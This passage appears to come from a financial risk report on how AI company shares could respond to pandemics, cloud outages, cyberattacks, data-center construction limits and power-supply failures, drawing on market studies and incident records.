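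The measure of resilience also misses indirect damage. It classed Boeing and Tripadvisor as resilient because their own work involved little close contact, but both depended on travel. Many AI companies would also count as resilient on this measure, even if their customers could no longer pay.

Papanikolaou and Schmidt (2022), in *Working Remotely and the Supply-Side Impact of COVID-19*, compared industries by the percentage of their workers who could not work from home. Industries with a higher percentage lost more jobs and had worse share returns, analysts cut their revenue forecasts further, and their companies became more likely to default. Industries that can work remotely make up a larger part of the stock market than of the economy as a whole, which helps explain why share indexes recovered while unemployment was still very high.

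Lower-paid workers in industries that could not go remote, especially women with young children, were about 15 percentage points more likely to be unemployed than comparable workers elsewhere, according to MIT Sloan. These workers typically own few shares, so their losses did little to make shareholders poorer.

### The causes of the surge

#### Demand for digital services

Lockdowns moved work, shopping and entertainment online within weeks. Zoom's active users rose from under 13 million in February 2020 to more than 300 million in April, and Netflix's subscriber numbers grew 22%, as The Hill reported. Demand for cloud computing also rose as more people worked from home.

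The pandemic largely sped up an existing trend in share prices. McKinsey's *The impact of COVID-19 on capital markets, one year in* examined 5,000 of the world's largest companies and found that 25 of them accounted for 40% of the total value gained in the year to February 2021. Most were in technology, chips or electric vehicles, and as a group they had been far ahead of the market before the pandemic. In the 2020 version of their paper, Pagano and colleagues found that resilient companies had also outperformed vulnerable ones by a similar margin between 2014 and 2019. Growing awareness of pandemic risk may explain this, but a simpler explanation is that software companies were growing quickly anyway, in which case some of their gain in 2020 would have happened without the virus.

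#### Interest rates

The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 1.9% at the end of 2019 to 0.9% a year later. In the simple valuation formula with a discount rate of 8% and growth of 5%, cutting the discount rate by one percentage point raises a share's price by 50%, which is more than the Nasdaq gained in 2020.

Lower rates could therefore explain the entire surge, but the calculation can't show that they did. Bond returns fell partly because investors expected a weaker economy, and that expectation should also have lowered their forecasts of company profits. Investors may also have demanded a larger extra return for holding shares in such an uncertain year. Either change would have offset some of the boost to share prices from lower rates.

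Price-to-earnings ratios give some further evidence that falling interest rates were not the only cause of the rise in share prices. In August 2020 the 100 largest Nasdaq companies outside finance traded at 36 times their yearly earnings, compared with an average of 22 over the previous ten years. ThinkAdvisor calculated that their profits would have to grow by almost 20% a year for three years to bring the ratio back to average. Across McKinsey's 5,000 companies, however, the median ratio stayed at about 15, while the average in the top tenth of performers rose from 25 to 40. If falling rates had been the only cause, the ratios of fast-growing companies would have risen most, because more of their value lies in the distant future, but the typical company's ratio should have risen too.

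The events of 2022 fit this account. Ten-year bond yields rose from 1.5% to 3.9% that year, and technology shares fell further than the wider market. But people were also returning to shops and offices, so investors had reason to expect slower growth from companies such as Zoom.

#### Central bank purchases and public spending

On March 23, 2020, the Federal Reserve announced two new programs to support lending to large companies. It also bought government bonds, and its total assets grew from about $4.2 trillion in February to $7.4 trillion by the end of the year. On March 27, the US government approved a $2 trillion relief package.

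Share prices reached their lowest point on the day of the Federal Reserve's announcement. Over that week, according to Ramelli and Wagner, the penalty on companies with weak finances partly reversed but remained large. In the published version of their paper, they found that debt and cash still mattered after the Federal Reserve intervened in the bond market. The support evidently helped, but investors still did not expect every indebted company to survive.

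Government spending also increased demand for digital services. Aid let households keep their subscriptions and buy new laptops, and let employers keep paying for software. Some of the demand that looks like an effect of lockdowns therefore depended on public money.

#### Working power, networks and delivery

People could work and shop from home only because they still had electricity, an internet connection and parcel deliveries. In rich countries these services kept running almost everywhere, although a chip shortage held back some products. No similar group of countries had both the virus and power failures, so the 2020 record cannot show how much technology shares would have lost if these services had failed.

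#### How far studies can divide the credit

Event studies are badly suited to measuring the effect of interest rates or government spending because they subtract the market's overall movement, including any rise a policy causes across all shares. They can show that investors preferred companies whose staff could work from home, but not how much lower all prices would have been without the Federal Reserve's intervention.

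Other methods can roughly separate expected profits from discount rates. Ramelli and Wagner cite research by Gormsen and Koijen, who used contracts on future dividends to estimate how far investors had lowered their growth forecasts. The market fell much more in March than those forecasts implied, so a rise in the discount rate must have caused a large part of the crash. If the discount rate then fell back, that would also explain part of the recovery.

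Pagano and colleagues used the prices of share options to estimate the returns investors required. For the month ahead, the required yearly return fell by 5.4 percentage points for resilient companies and rose by 4.4 points for vulnerable ones, widening the gap between them by 9.8 points. In the same period, the two groups' share prices diverged by about 12%. If required returns explained all of this divergence, investors must have expected the wider gap in returns to last about 15 months. If they expected it to close sooner, the rest of the divergence came from changed expectations of profit.

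The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that demand largely decided which companies gained most, and that interest rates and public money had a large effect on how high their share prices went. It does not support a numerical split, such as 60% for demand and 40% for policy. Even with perfect data, the shares would not add up neatly, because the causes depended on one another.

### The influenza pandemic of 1918

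The 1918 influenza pandemic was far deadlier than COVID-19, but it had little visible effect on American share prices. *The Unprecedented Stock Market Reaction to COVID-19* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2020) used newspaper reports to find the causes of large daily movements in American share prices since 1900. Newspapers attributed none of the movements before 2020 to a pandemic.

Baker and colleagues think share prices reacted more strongly in 2020 mainly because governments restricted business and people chose to stay away from others. Both responses do more damage in an economy made up mostly of services. In 1918 cities typically closed theaters, schools and other gathering places for about four weeks but let most businesses stay open.

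#### Deaths, output and share returns across countries

*The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020) collects death rates for 48 countries and estimates that the 1918 influenza killed about 40 million people, or 2.1% of the world's population. The rate ranged from 0.2% in Uruguay to 5.8% in Kenya, and was 0.5% in the United States and 5.2% in India. Many of the dead were healthy young adults, so the disease removed more people from the workforce than an illness that mainly kills the old.

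The First World War ended in the middle of the pandemic, which makes their economic effects hard to separate. To separate them, Barro and colleagues relied on the many countries that had influenza but did not fight. They compared yearly changes in each country between 1901 and 1929 with its influenza deaths and its combat deaths. The table gives their estimates and figures that follow from them. Real returns are returns after inflation.

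| | Influenza at the world death rate (2.1%) | Influenza at the US death rate (0.52%) | War at the average combat death rate (0.47%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | −6% | −1.5% | −8% |
| Consumption per person | −8% | −2% | −10% |
| Real return on shares | −28 points | −7 points | −19 points |
| Real return on government bills | −14 points | −4 points | −13 points |
| Inflation | +21 points | +5 points | +13 points |

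The estimated loss of 28 points on shares is large but very uncertain. It uses data from 27 countries, and its rough 95% range runs from a loss of about 60 points to a gain of about 7. The result for government bills is much more certain. Bills lost value mainly because of inflation, so people who had moved their savings into this supposedly safe asset would also have lost money.

#### The American stock market

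*What Happened to the US Economy During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?* (Velde, 2020) uses weekly and monthly records to look more closely at the United States. Between August 14, 1918, when newspapers first mentioned the disease's arrival, and October 18, when deaths peaked at 20,000 a week, the Dow rose by 9%. The index returned to its summer level after the war ended in November, then gained 50% in the nine months from late February 1919. It halved in the recession of 1920 and 1921.

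Industrial output fell by 20% between July 1918 and January 1919 but recovered almost immediately. Fewer businesses failed than before the pandemic. Chains of cheap general stores lost 13% of their sales in October, while sales at two large mail-order companies were 13% higher in November than in August. Velde calls the mail-order gain an early version of the "Amazon effect". In the published version of the study, Velde attributes most of the short recession to the end of the war, when the government bought fewer military goods.

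Other economists think the influenza did hurt share prices. In *Do Global Pandemics Matter for Stock Prices?*, Del Angel, Fohlin and Weidenmier (2021) built a weekly index of 149 shares on the New York Stock Exchange from September 1918 to March 1920. The index tended to be lower when influenza deaths were higher, with a correlation of −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. They also used a statistical model that predicts prices, deaths and war news from their values in the previous two weeks. In forecasts 16 weeks ahead, unexpected changes in deaths accounted for 24% of the model's errors in predicting share prices, and war news for about 4%.

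The two findings are less contradictory than they look. The index of 149 shares gives small companies the same weight as large ones, while the Dow of that time contained only 20 large industrial companies. Del Angel and colleagues' sample also starts in September, which leaves out most of that year's war news, and they accept that a longer sample would probably give the war more importance. Their measure of war news counts articles containing words such as "casualties" or "invasion", so it doesn't distinguish victories from defeats. Deaths fell over the same months as the economy returned to peacetime work, so some of the correlation probably reflects the recovery from the war. Influenza may well have held share prices down modestly, but there was no crash like that of March 2020.

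#### Closures and public money

*Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2020) compares American cities that acted early and firmly with those that did less. Peak death rates were about 45% lower in the stricter cities. Trade reports from 25 cities show that business was disrupted from September 1918 to February 1919, to a similar degree in strict and lenient cities. The disease itself seems to have caused much of the disruption by making workers ill.

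This comparison may not carry over to lockdowns on the scale of 2020. Correia and colleagues urge caution because the 1918 influenza was deadlier for people of working age and the closures then were much milder. Among the cities Velde examined, public transport use fell most in San Francisco, by only 20%.

The government supported the American economy heavily during both pandemics. In 1918 it ran a deficit of 20% of national output to pay for the war, and the Federal Reserve lent to banks at low rates so that they and their customers could buy war bonds. The deficit in 2020 was about 15% of output. Neither case therefore shows how American shares would perform in a severe pandemic if the government could not or would not spend on this scale.

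### Applying the 2020 record to AI companies

Like the companies whose shares rose in 2020, AI companies have staff who can work from home and customers who buy the product over the internet. If illness keeps workers away, employers may also use AI to do some of the absent workers' tasks. This was not possible on a large scale in 2020, so a similar pandemic might raise demand for AI more than the 2020 pandemic raised demand for video calls.

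Anthropic's finances are less similar to those of Alphabet and Microsoft, which each had more than $100 billion in cash and short-term investments when COVID-19 began, along with large profits from established businesses. Anthropic also has plenty of cash, but it has committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, which is about 20 years of revenue at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue is growing quickly and the payments are spread over many years, but if revenue stopped growing, the commitments would strain the company much as debt does.

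How much an AI company's debt would matter depends partly on which study of 2020 is the better guide. Ramelli and Wagner found that companies with high debt suffered badly in the crash. Pagano and colleagues identified resilient companies by how their share and option prices behaved, and found that these companies tended to hold more cash but did not have noticeably less debt. The findings may differ because emergency lending rescued indebted companies once the worst of the panic had passed. An AI company with large commitments could probably survive a few weeks like those of March 2020, but it would be in much more danger if customers stopped spending for two years or if lenders received no public support.

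Selling mainly to businesses gives AI firms some protection in a pandemic, because many of the heaviest users of AI are software companies, banks and law firms, whose employees can work from home. Remote work did not protect every such industry in 2020. Many software companies' shares rose strongly, but bank shares were still 19% below their pre-pandemic high seven months after the market's lowest point, according to McKinsey. Businesses facing losses can also cancel software contracts, just as advertisers cut their budgets in spring 2020. Because AI competes with human workers for some tasks, a pandemic that makes workers scarce, as influenza briefly did in 1918, strengthens the case for buying it. A slump that leaves many people unemployed could weaken that case, because employers would have less work to do and could hire people more cheaply.

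Investors may also respond differently next time. Few people had bought Zoom shares in 2019 as protection against a pandemic, so the jump in demand came as a surprise. Today's AI share prices may already include some of the gain investors expect from another pandemic.

For staff, the length of the fall could matter as much as its depth. The Nasdaq set a new record in June 2020, less than four months after its previous peak, so a 180-day lock-up that began at that peak would have outlasted the crash. Employees who kept their jobs and did not have to sell had no permanent losses. Those at companies that cut staff fared worse. Airbnb, for example, laid off a quarter of its workforce that spring, The Hill reported.

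A slower decline like that of 2022 would be worse for insiders who keep their shares in hope of a recovery. It would also be more likely if governments had less freedom to respond. In 2020 inflation was low, so the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates and buy bonds without an immediate rise in consumer prices. A pandemic that began when inflation was already high, or that disrupted supplies enough to raise it quickly, could combine the crash of March 2020 with the rate increases of 2022, which technology shares did not face together in either year.

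## Market reactions to cloud outages, cyberattacks and limits on data centers

Technology companies did well in 2020 partly because electricity and networks kept working. An attack on infrastructure could take that advantage away. The closest stock market evidence comes from service failures at cloud companies, which rent out computing power from their own data centers and run many of the best-known AI services.

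### How cloud services concentrate risk

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure services. Each groups its data centers into regions, such as Northern Virginia or Ireland, and divides most regions into zones with separate power and cooling. A customer that runs copies of its software in two zones can keep operating if a fire destroys one.

This protection works well only if the zones fail independently. If each zone is down on one day in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will be down on one day in a million. But the zones in a region share control software, which checks customers' identities, directs traffic and starts new machines. If a fault in that software stops the whole region on one day in 10,000, the two copies will fail together about 100 times as often as the customer expected.

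Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in Northern Virginia on October 20, 2025. Two automated programs were updating the address record for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One ran late and replaced the new record with an old one. The other then deleted the old record as out of date, which left no address. The database was otherwise working, but other software could not find it. Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers had a large backlog. Full recovery took about 15 hours.

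Heavy traffic can also spread a fault. Microsoft's email service failed on November 12, 2026, because of a dormant defect in Windows, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026). Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, the Teams meeting service had shifted traffic onto the email system's gateway servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers could normally have handled these conditions together, but the defect caused them to stop responding.

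Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that gateway capacity fell by 14% and that more than 80% of the affected servers then failed. With 14% fewer servers, each remaining one carries 16% more traffic. If 80% fail and the system sends their traffic to the rest, each remaining server carries five times its earlier load and will probably fail too. Endicott's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that a containment system that should have limited the damage did not work.

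Companies that own all their computers can still share a weak point. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, the company sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days.

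### Losses and share prices

The table compares these three failures with drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Figures in parentheses show the change in the S&P 500 over the same period.

| Case | Duration | Estimated customer losses | Responsible or affected firm's shares, first full trading day | Shares later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Days, for many machines | $5.4 billion at large US companies | −11% (−0.7%) | 0% by the end of 2024 (+6%) |
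| AWS, October 2025 | About 15 hours | $500 million to $650 million at US companies | +1.6% (+1.1%) | +8% by the end of 2025 (+3%) |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | About 18 hours severe, 38 in all | $100 million to $700 million in insured losses | Just over −3% at the lowest point (−0.4% at the close) | Less than a month has passed |
| Strikes on AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | Weeks or longer | No reliable total | About −1% (almost unchanged) | War moved all share prices |

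The loss estimates cover different groups of companies and kinds of loss, so they give only a rough idea of relative size.

#### CrowdStrike and Amazon

CrowdStrike's shares kept falling after the first day, and by early August they were more than a third below their pre-outage price, although other technology shares were also falling by then. Investors had reason to fear lawsuits and canceled contracts. Delta Air Lines, which canceled about 7,000 flights, estimated its losses at around $500 million. But CrowdStrike kept nearly all of its customers, and its shares had returned to their pre-outage price by November.

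Amazon's shares rose on the day of its outage. Ten days later, the company reported its fastest cloud growth in almost three years, and the shares gained nearly 10% in a day. Any damage from the outage was too small to notice alongside this news.

The contrast probably reflects what the two companies sell. CrowdStrike depends on one family of products, which are meant to keep computers safe and running. Amazon also sells retail goods and advertising, and its cloud customers need months to move a large system to another provider. An AI developer such as Anthropic is closer to CrowdStrike because it depends mainly on one kind of product, and many customers can switch to a rival's model quickly. A serious failure that it caused might therefore hurt its shares more than the AWS outage hurt Amazon's.

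If a shared supplier fails, however, an AI company's rivals may go down too. The AWS outage took Perplexity's AI search service offline. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which directs and protects web traffic, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Customers had less reason to blame either developer. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so neither had a share price that could react.

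#### Microsoft's outage and the run of failures in November 2026

A Microsoft outage that began at about 12:35 p.m. Eastern time on November 12 affected more than 70 countries, according to *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026). It delayed court cases and one company's earnings call, and British pharmacists warned that it might slow prescriptions. It also disabled features of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, that rely on users' mailbox data. Microsoft restored service to the last regions on November 14 and later declared an internal "Code Red", according to *Microsoft Declares ‘Code Red’ After Massive Outage* (Anastasakos, 2026).

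Howard (2026) reports in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* that estimates of insured losses ranged from less than $100 million to $700 million. Insurance covers only part of the damage. 97 Rock's *How Much Did Outlook Crash Cost Microsoft?* (2026) puts lost productivity and interrupted business worldwide at $7 billion. A local radio station is a weak source for such a number, but the figure is not absurd, since it comes to about $16 for each of the 450 million users who lost their email, less than an hour's pay for many office workers.

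Microsoft itself lost much less. Judson Althoff, who runs its commercial business, said the outage would take 1 to 2 percentage points off the yearly growth of its business cloud subscriptions, or more than $200 million even at the low end. *We Let the World Down* (Ehsan, 2026) contrasts this with CNBC's estimate of nearly $500 million, but the two are close, because two points of growth would be worth more than $400 million. Even CNBC's figure is only about 0.5% of the revenue Microsoft expects for the quarter.

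Microsoft's share price fell by far more than these sums would justify. The German site FinanzNachrichten reported in *Outlook offline* (2026) that the shares were down just over 3% at one point during the outage. For a company worth about $3.5 trillion, that is around $105 billion, more than 200 times CNBC's estimate of the lost revenue. Investors may have feared lasting damage to customers' trust. Large customers can demand lower prices when they renew their contracts, and some may hesitate to pay extra for Copilot if the service it runs on is unreliable.

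Other news was also pushing technology shares down, including Jensen Huang's resignation that week as chief executive of Nvidia. On November 13, the Nasdaq lost 0.91% and the S&P 500 lost 0.40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.4% as Tech Drags* (2026). Some of Microsoft's fall was therefore unrelated to email. The shares fell another 2.4% on December 1, the day Althoff spoke, but Ehsan notes that nobody has said whether he spoke before or after the market closed.

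Several other organizations had failures in the same week. A faulty router at the Federal Aviation Administration led airlines to cancel more than 12,000 flights. United Airlines lost some pilots' software applications for half an hour. A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down on November 17. Apple and the bank JPMorgan Chase also had outages.

Officials and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused any of them. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, pointed instead to organizations fixing security flaws on a much larger scale. AI models had found thousands of flaws in a few months, and engineers who rush out fixes are more likely to break something.

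The stock market fell on November 17, and reporters disagreed about the reason. Venema (2026), in *Dow Dives 848 Points as NSA Outage Wrecks Tech*, linked the fall to the NSA outage. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) attributed it to a continuing sell-off before Nvidia's quarterly results. The S&P 500 lost 1.03% that day and Salesforce lost 9.45%, but Nvidia lost only 0.44%. These figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Nervous investors may have treated the outage as one more reason to sell shares they already wanted to sell.

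### Physical strikes and deliberate attacks

#### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers during the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. Amazon confirmed direct hits on two facilities in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting ruined more equipment.

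Many customers who had spread their software across zones still lost service because two of the three zones in the Emirates failed. Banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported problems. Amazon warned that the physical damage would make recovery slow and urged customers to move their work to other regions.

Amazon's shares lost only about 1% on the next trading day. The two regions were a small part of a worldwide business, and customers could move to data centers outside the war zone. Strikes on Northern Virginia would threaten far more of Amazon's business. Investors were also judging how the war would affect oil prices, so the small fall is weak evidence of how they valued the damage.

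#### Cyberattacks

NotPetya, the worst cyberattack on business so far, did far more damage than a typical cloud outage. Russian military hackers released it in June 2017, and it spread from Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data on computers around the world. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and lost up to $300 million.

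Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) found in *Pirates without Borders* that customers the program never reached lost about four times as much profit as the infected companies that supplied them. An AI company with well-protected computers could lose money in the same way if an attack disrupted its customers or suppliers.

Most successful cyberattacks have a small effect on the victim's share price. In *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (2021), Kamiya and colleagues found an average fall of about 1% when attackers stole customers' financial data, and little effect otherwise. Their sample consists largely of data thefts, which rarely stop a company from operating, so the findings are a poor guide to how investors would react to an attack that shut down an AI company's data centers for weeks.

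### The limits of evidence from short outages

These cases are good evidence about brief failures that engineers can repair. They support the valuation formula's prediction that losing a few days of revenue barely reduces a large company's value. They also show that the initial fall in the share price can be much larger than the lasting one.

Market reactions to short outages are poor evidence about long failures. Damage does not grow in proportion to time, so the effect of a 60-day outage can't be estimated by multiplying the effect of a one-day outage by 60. An office that loses email for a day sends its messages the next morning. After a month without email, it has moved to another provider, or it has lost customers of its own and cut its spending. A cloud company can pay its staff and suppliers out of savings for a while, but a younger company with large compute commitments may run out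 of cash.

In each of the software failures, unaffected companies could also help the affected ones recover. Power stations and phone networks kept working, technicians could travel, and customers could use a rival's service. A sustained grid attack could remove all this help and stop several cloud companies at once, whatever backup power they had.

In the cases from 2024 to 2026, the responsible firms could publish a cause and correct it within weeks. Investors also knew that the danger had passed once engineers fixed the fault. After a deliberate attack, fear of another could keep the discount rate high even when every data center was back in service.

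### The sell-off of November 5, 2026

AI shares fell much further in a single day after the 2026 US midterm elections, although no data center had failed. On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in many places backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict new data centers. Two days later the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and ended 11.9% below its October record, according to Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). That put the Nasdaq in what investors call a correction, a fall of more than 10% from a peak.

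The next table uses closing figures from the Associated Press and from Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*.

| Company | Main link to AI data centers | Change on November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Sells chips to them | −17.3% |
| CoreWeave | Borrows to build them and rents out the chips | −9.8% |
| Nvidia | Sells chips to them | −9.3% |
| GE Vernova | Sells power equipment to them | −7.5% |
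| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet | Own many of them already | −2% to −4% |

#### Why future capacity matters so much

An outage interrupts a company's revenue, but a limit on construction can lower its growth for years. In the valuation formula with a discount rate of 8% and growth of 5%, losing one day's revenue while costs continue lowers a company's value by about 0.08%. If investors instead cut their forecast of its yearly growth from 5% to 4.7%, its value falls by 9%, close to Nvidia's loss.

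Analysts lowered their forecasts. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology. Ives estimated that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States would never be built, and that up to 20% could face a much longer approval process. He now expected growth in the industry's investment to peak in 2027 rather than 2028 or 2029.

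Shares in companies that already own many data centers fell less than the index. If new sites are hard to build, existing ones become scarcer and their owners can charge more. These companies may also save money by avoiding wasteful construction. CoreWeave had less protection because it had borrowed heavily and needed to keep growing.

Limits on data center construction make computing more expensive for AI developers and could slow the training of new models, but a developer with long-term, fixed-price contracts would have an advantage over rivals without them. Anthropic did not list its shares until two weeks later, so the sell-off does not directly measure how investors would have valued this trade-off.

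#### Other explanations

The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole fall to the vote. Investors knew most of the election results by Wednesday, November 4, when the Dow rose 3%. The Dow then fell 3.4% on Thursday, leaving it only about 0.5% below its level before the results. An event study that began on Wednesday would show almost no reaction across large companies, while one limited to Thursday would show a steep fall.

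The fall in CoreWeave's shares suggests the vote did affect the market. Oreskovic reported that by Thursday afternoon they were down 9% for the day and 18% over two days, which implies a fall of about 10% on Wednesday, while the wider market was rising. Investors seem to have marked down the most exposed company at once and the rest of the industry a day later. In between, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States would get harder and that large cloud companies were considering building abroad.

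Interest rates and the economy do not explain the fall well. Investors had worried for months about the cost of borrowing for new data centers, but the ten-year US Treasury yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on Thursday. New figures on unemployment claims and productivity were better than economists had expected. Oil rose 3.9% because of the war with Iran, but it had dropped nearly 9% the day before.

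Fear that AI shares were already too expensive is a more likely second cause. Nvidia and AMD both sell chips to data centers, so the loss of some future sites cannot easily explain why AMD fell almost twice as far as Nvidia. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, rose by more than 65% in a day, so investors' discount rate probably rose too. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that market coverage did not establish that the election was the only cause.

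AI shares also kept falling after investors had had time to absorb the vote. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the S&P 500 fell another 3.7%, again driven by AI companies, according to the Associated Press article *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). The vote probably triggered the November 5 sell-off, but the sell-off was much larger because share prices depended on many years of rapid growth. A misuse catastrophe could have a similar effect if it made investors doubt that future growth, even if it damaged no data centers.

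## What data centers need from power grids and chip suppliers

The November sell-off was mostly about data centers not yet built. An AI company earns its current revenue from chips that are already running, but much of its share price depends on chips it has yet to install. Running existing chips requires electricity, cooling, a network connection and regular repairs, while adding new ones requires a chain of specialist suppliers on three continents. A misuse catastrophe could stop a company from running its existing chips without affecting the supply of new ones, or the reverse.

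### From the substation to the chip

A large data center usually draws power from a high-voltage transmission line. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and equipment inside the building lowers it further, to about one volt at the chip. A voltage dip lasting a few hundredths of a second can crash a server, so most commercial sites have backup batteries and generators.

The batteries are part of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over as soon as the grid voltage drops. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes the common designs in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some sites have central units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW), and others put small batteries in each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. The batteries usually last a few minutes, long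 enough to start a diesel generator. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries to keep the current flowing while the generator starts.

In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 44% of operators said they most commonly install twice as much power equipment as they need (2N), and 40% said they install one unit more than they need (N+1). If a site needs ten generators and each has a 1% chance of failing to start, the site has a 9.6% chance of falling short without a spare. One spare cuts this to about 0.5% if the failures are independent. The true risk is higher because contaminated fuel or a faulty switch can disable several generators at once.

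The generators must also power the cooling. The average site in the survey uses 1.52 MW for every 1 MW that reaches its computers, and cooling takes most of the difference. AI racks overheat much faster if cooling stops. The most common rack in the survey draws 4 to 5 kilowatts (kW), while Nvidia's large AI racks draw about 120 kW. If a 1.4-tonne rack absorbed all the heat it produced, it would warm by about 10°C a minute at 120 kW and by less than half a degree a minute at 5 kW.

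### Stored fuel and resupply

After the Texas freeze of 2021, the trade publication DCD interviewed data center operators, all of whom had at least 48 hours of diesel on site (*How data centers survived the Texas storm*, 2021). One Houston building had 65,000 gallons, enough for seven to ten days. Generators burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so that building must have been using only about 4 to 5.5 MW. The table applies the same rate to larger sites and assumes a tank truck carries 8,000 gallons.

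| Average load | Fuel for 48 hours | Trucks needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 17,000 gallons | 1 |
| 20 MW | 67,000 gallons | 4 |
| 1,000 MW | 3.4 million gallons | 210 |

A cloud company can supply a 20 MW site with fuel by truck as long as the roads are open and the supplier has fuel. A 1,000 MW site would need a truckload about every seven minutes, day and night.

Contracts can give a company priority for fuel deliveries. Digital Realty, which rents out data center space, has a supplier that promises a fuel truck within 24 hours and gives it the same priority as the US disaster agency and the Defense Department, Data Center Knowledge reports. But such a promise helps less when many priority customers need fuel at once. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said that industrial backup generators could supply 35,000 MW, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power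 during a freezing snowstorm* (2026). Running them all would take about 1.4 million barrels of diesel a day, more than a third of normal US consumption.

### How AI training sites differ

An ordinary cloud data center draws perhaps 10 to 50 MW, while the largest AI campuses are designed for more than 1,000 MW. Amazon has planned about 2,200 MW for its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic is the main user. OpenAI's partners have planned 1,200 MW in Abilene, Texas.

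Full backup power for sites of this size is expensive, and training needs it less than running finished models for customers does, because a company can save a model's progress at regular intervals and resume after a power failure. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a failure that erases one hour of work and stops the site for four more wastes about $1 million of chip time. Customers using a finished model notice an interruption immediately, so the sites that serve them need stronger protection.

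*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that operators have built some large training sites quickly, using designs from cryptocurrency mining that have relatively little backup. It describes a more recent trend toward stronger designs, but says that how often these sites fail, and why, is not yet well understood. An AI company that loses a training site might keep its current revenue but still fall behind its rivals.

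Training also puts unusual strain on the grid. Thousands of chips calculate together, then pause together to exchange results, so a site's demand can swing sharply within seconds. NERC has called the risk from these swings "high impact", according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

### Gas plants on site

A new grid connection can take years, so some AI developers generate their own power from natural gas. The Abilene campus has gas turbines with a capacity of about 360 MW, and xAI installed turbines at its Memphis site. Such plants can protect a site from transmission grid failures, but the site then depends on a gas pipeline.

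Gas is much harder to store than diesel. A 1,000 MW plant burns roughly 160 to 230 million cubic feet a day, and storing that much on site would require costly equipment to liquefy it. NERC, quoted in POWER Magazine, calls gas a "just-in-time fuel" that power plants cannot affordably stockpile. Turbines that can also burn diesel reduce the danger of a gas interruption, but at this scale they need convoys of trucks to deliver the diesel, as backup generators do.

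A site with both a gas plant and a full grid connection is safer than one with either alone, provided the two don't fail together, but they often share causes of failure. Many gas-fired power stations and data centers use the same pipelines, and some wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors run on electricity. An attack on the grid could therefore interrupt the gas supply to a site, even one that had disconnected from the grid as a precaution.

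### The record of power failures

#### Outage surveys

Data centers have become more reliable. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues found that 47% of operators had an outage with a noticeable impact in the three years before the 2026 survey, down from 74% in the 2020 edition. One in ten of the worst outages was serious or severe. Power problems caused 56% of the most recent outages, and 71% of operators who reported a cost put their most damaging outage at $100,000 or more. The results on causes come from only 85 respondents and those on costs from only 77, so small changes from year to year mean little.

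Most power-related outages begin inside the data center. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators about the most common causes of theirs, and 39% named the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), 34% the transfer switch that moves the site to another power source, and 28% the generators. The Uptime Institute, the data center advisory company that runs the surveys, does not count grid failure as a cause because it expects a well-designed site to survive one. The surveys are therefore good evidence about faulty equipment but weak evidence about grid outages that outlast a site's fuel.

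#### The Texas freeze of February 2021

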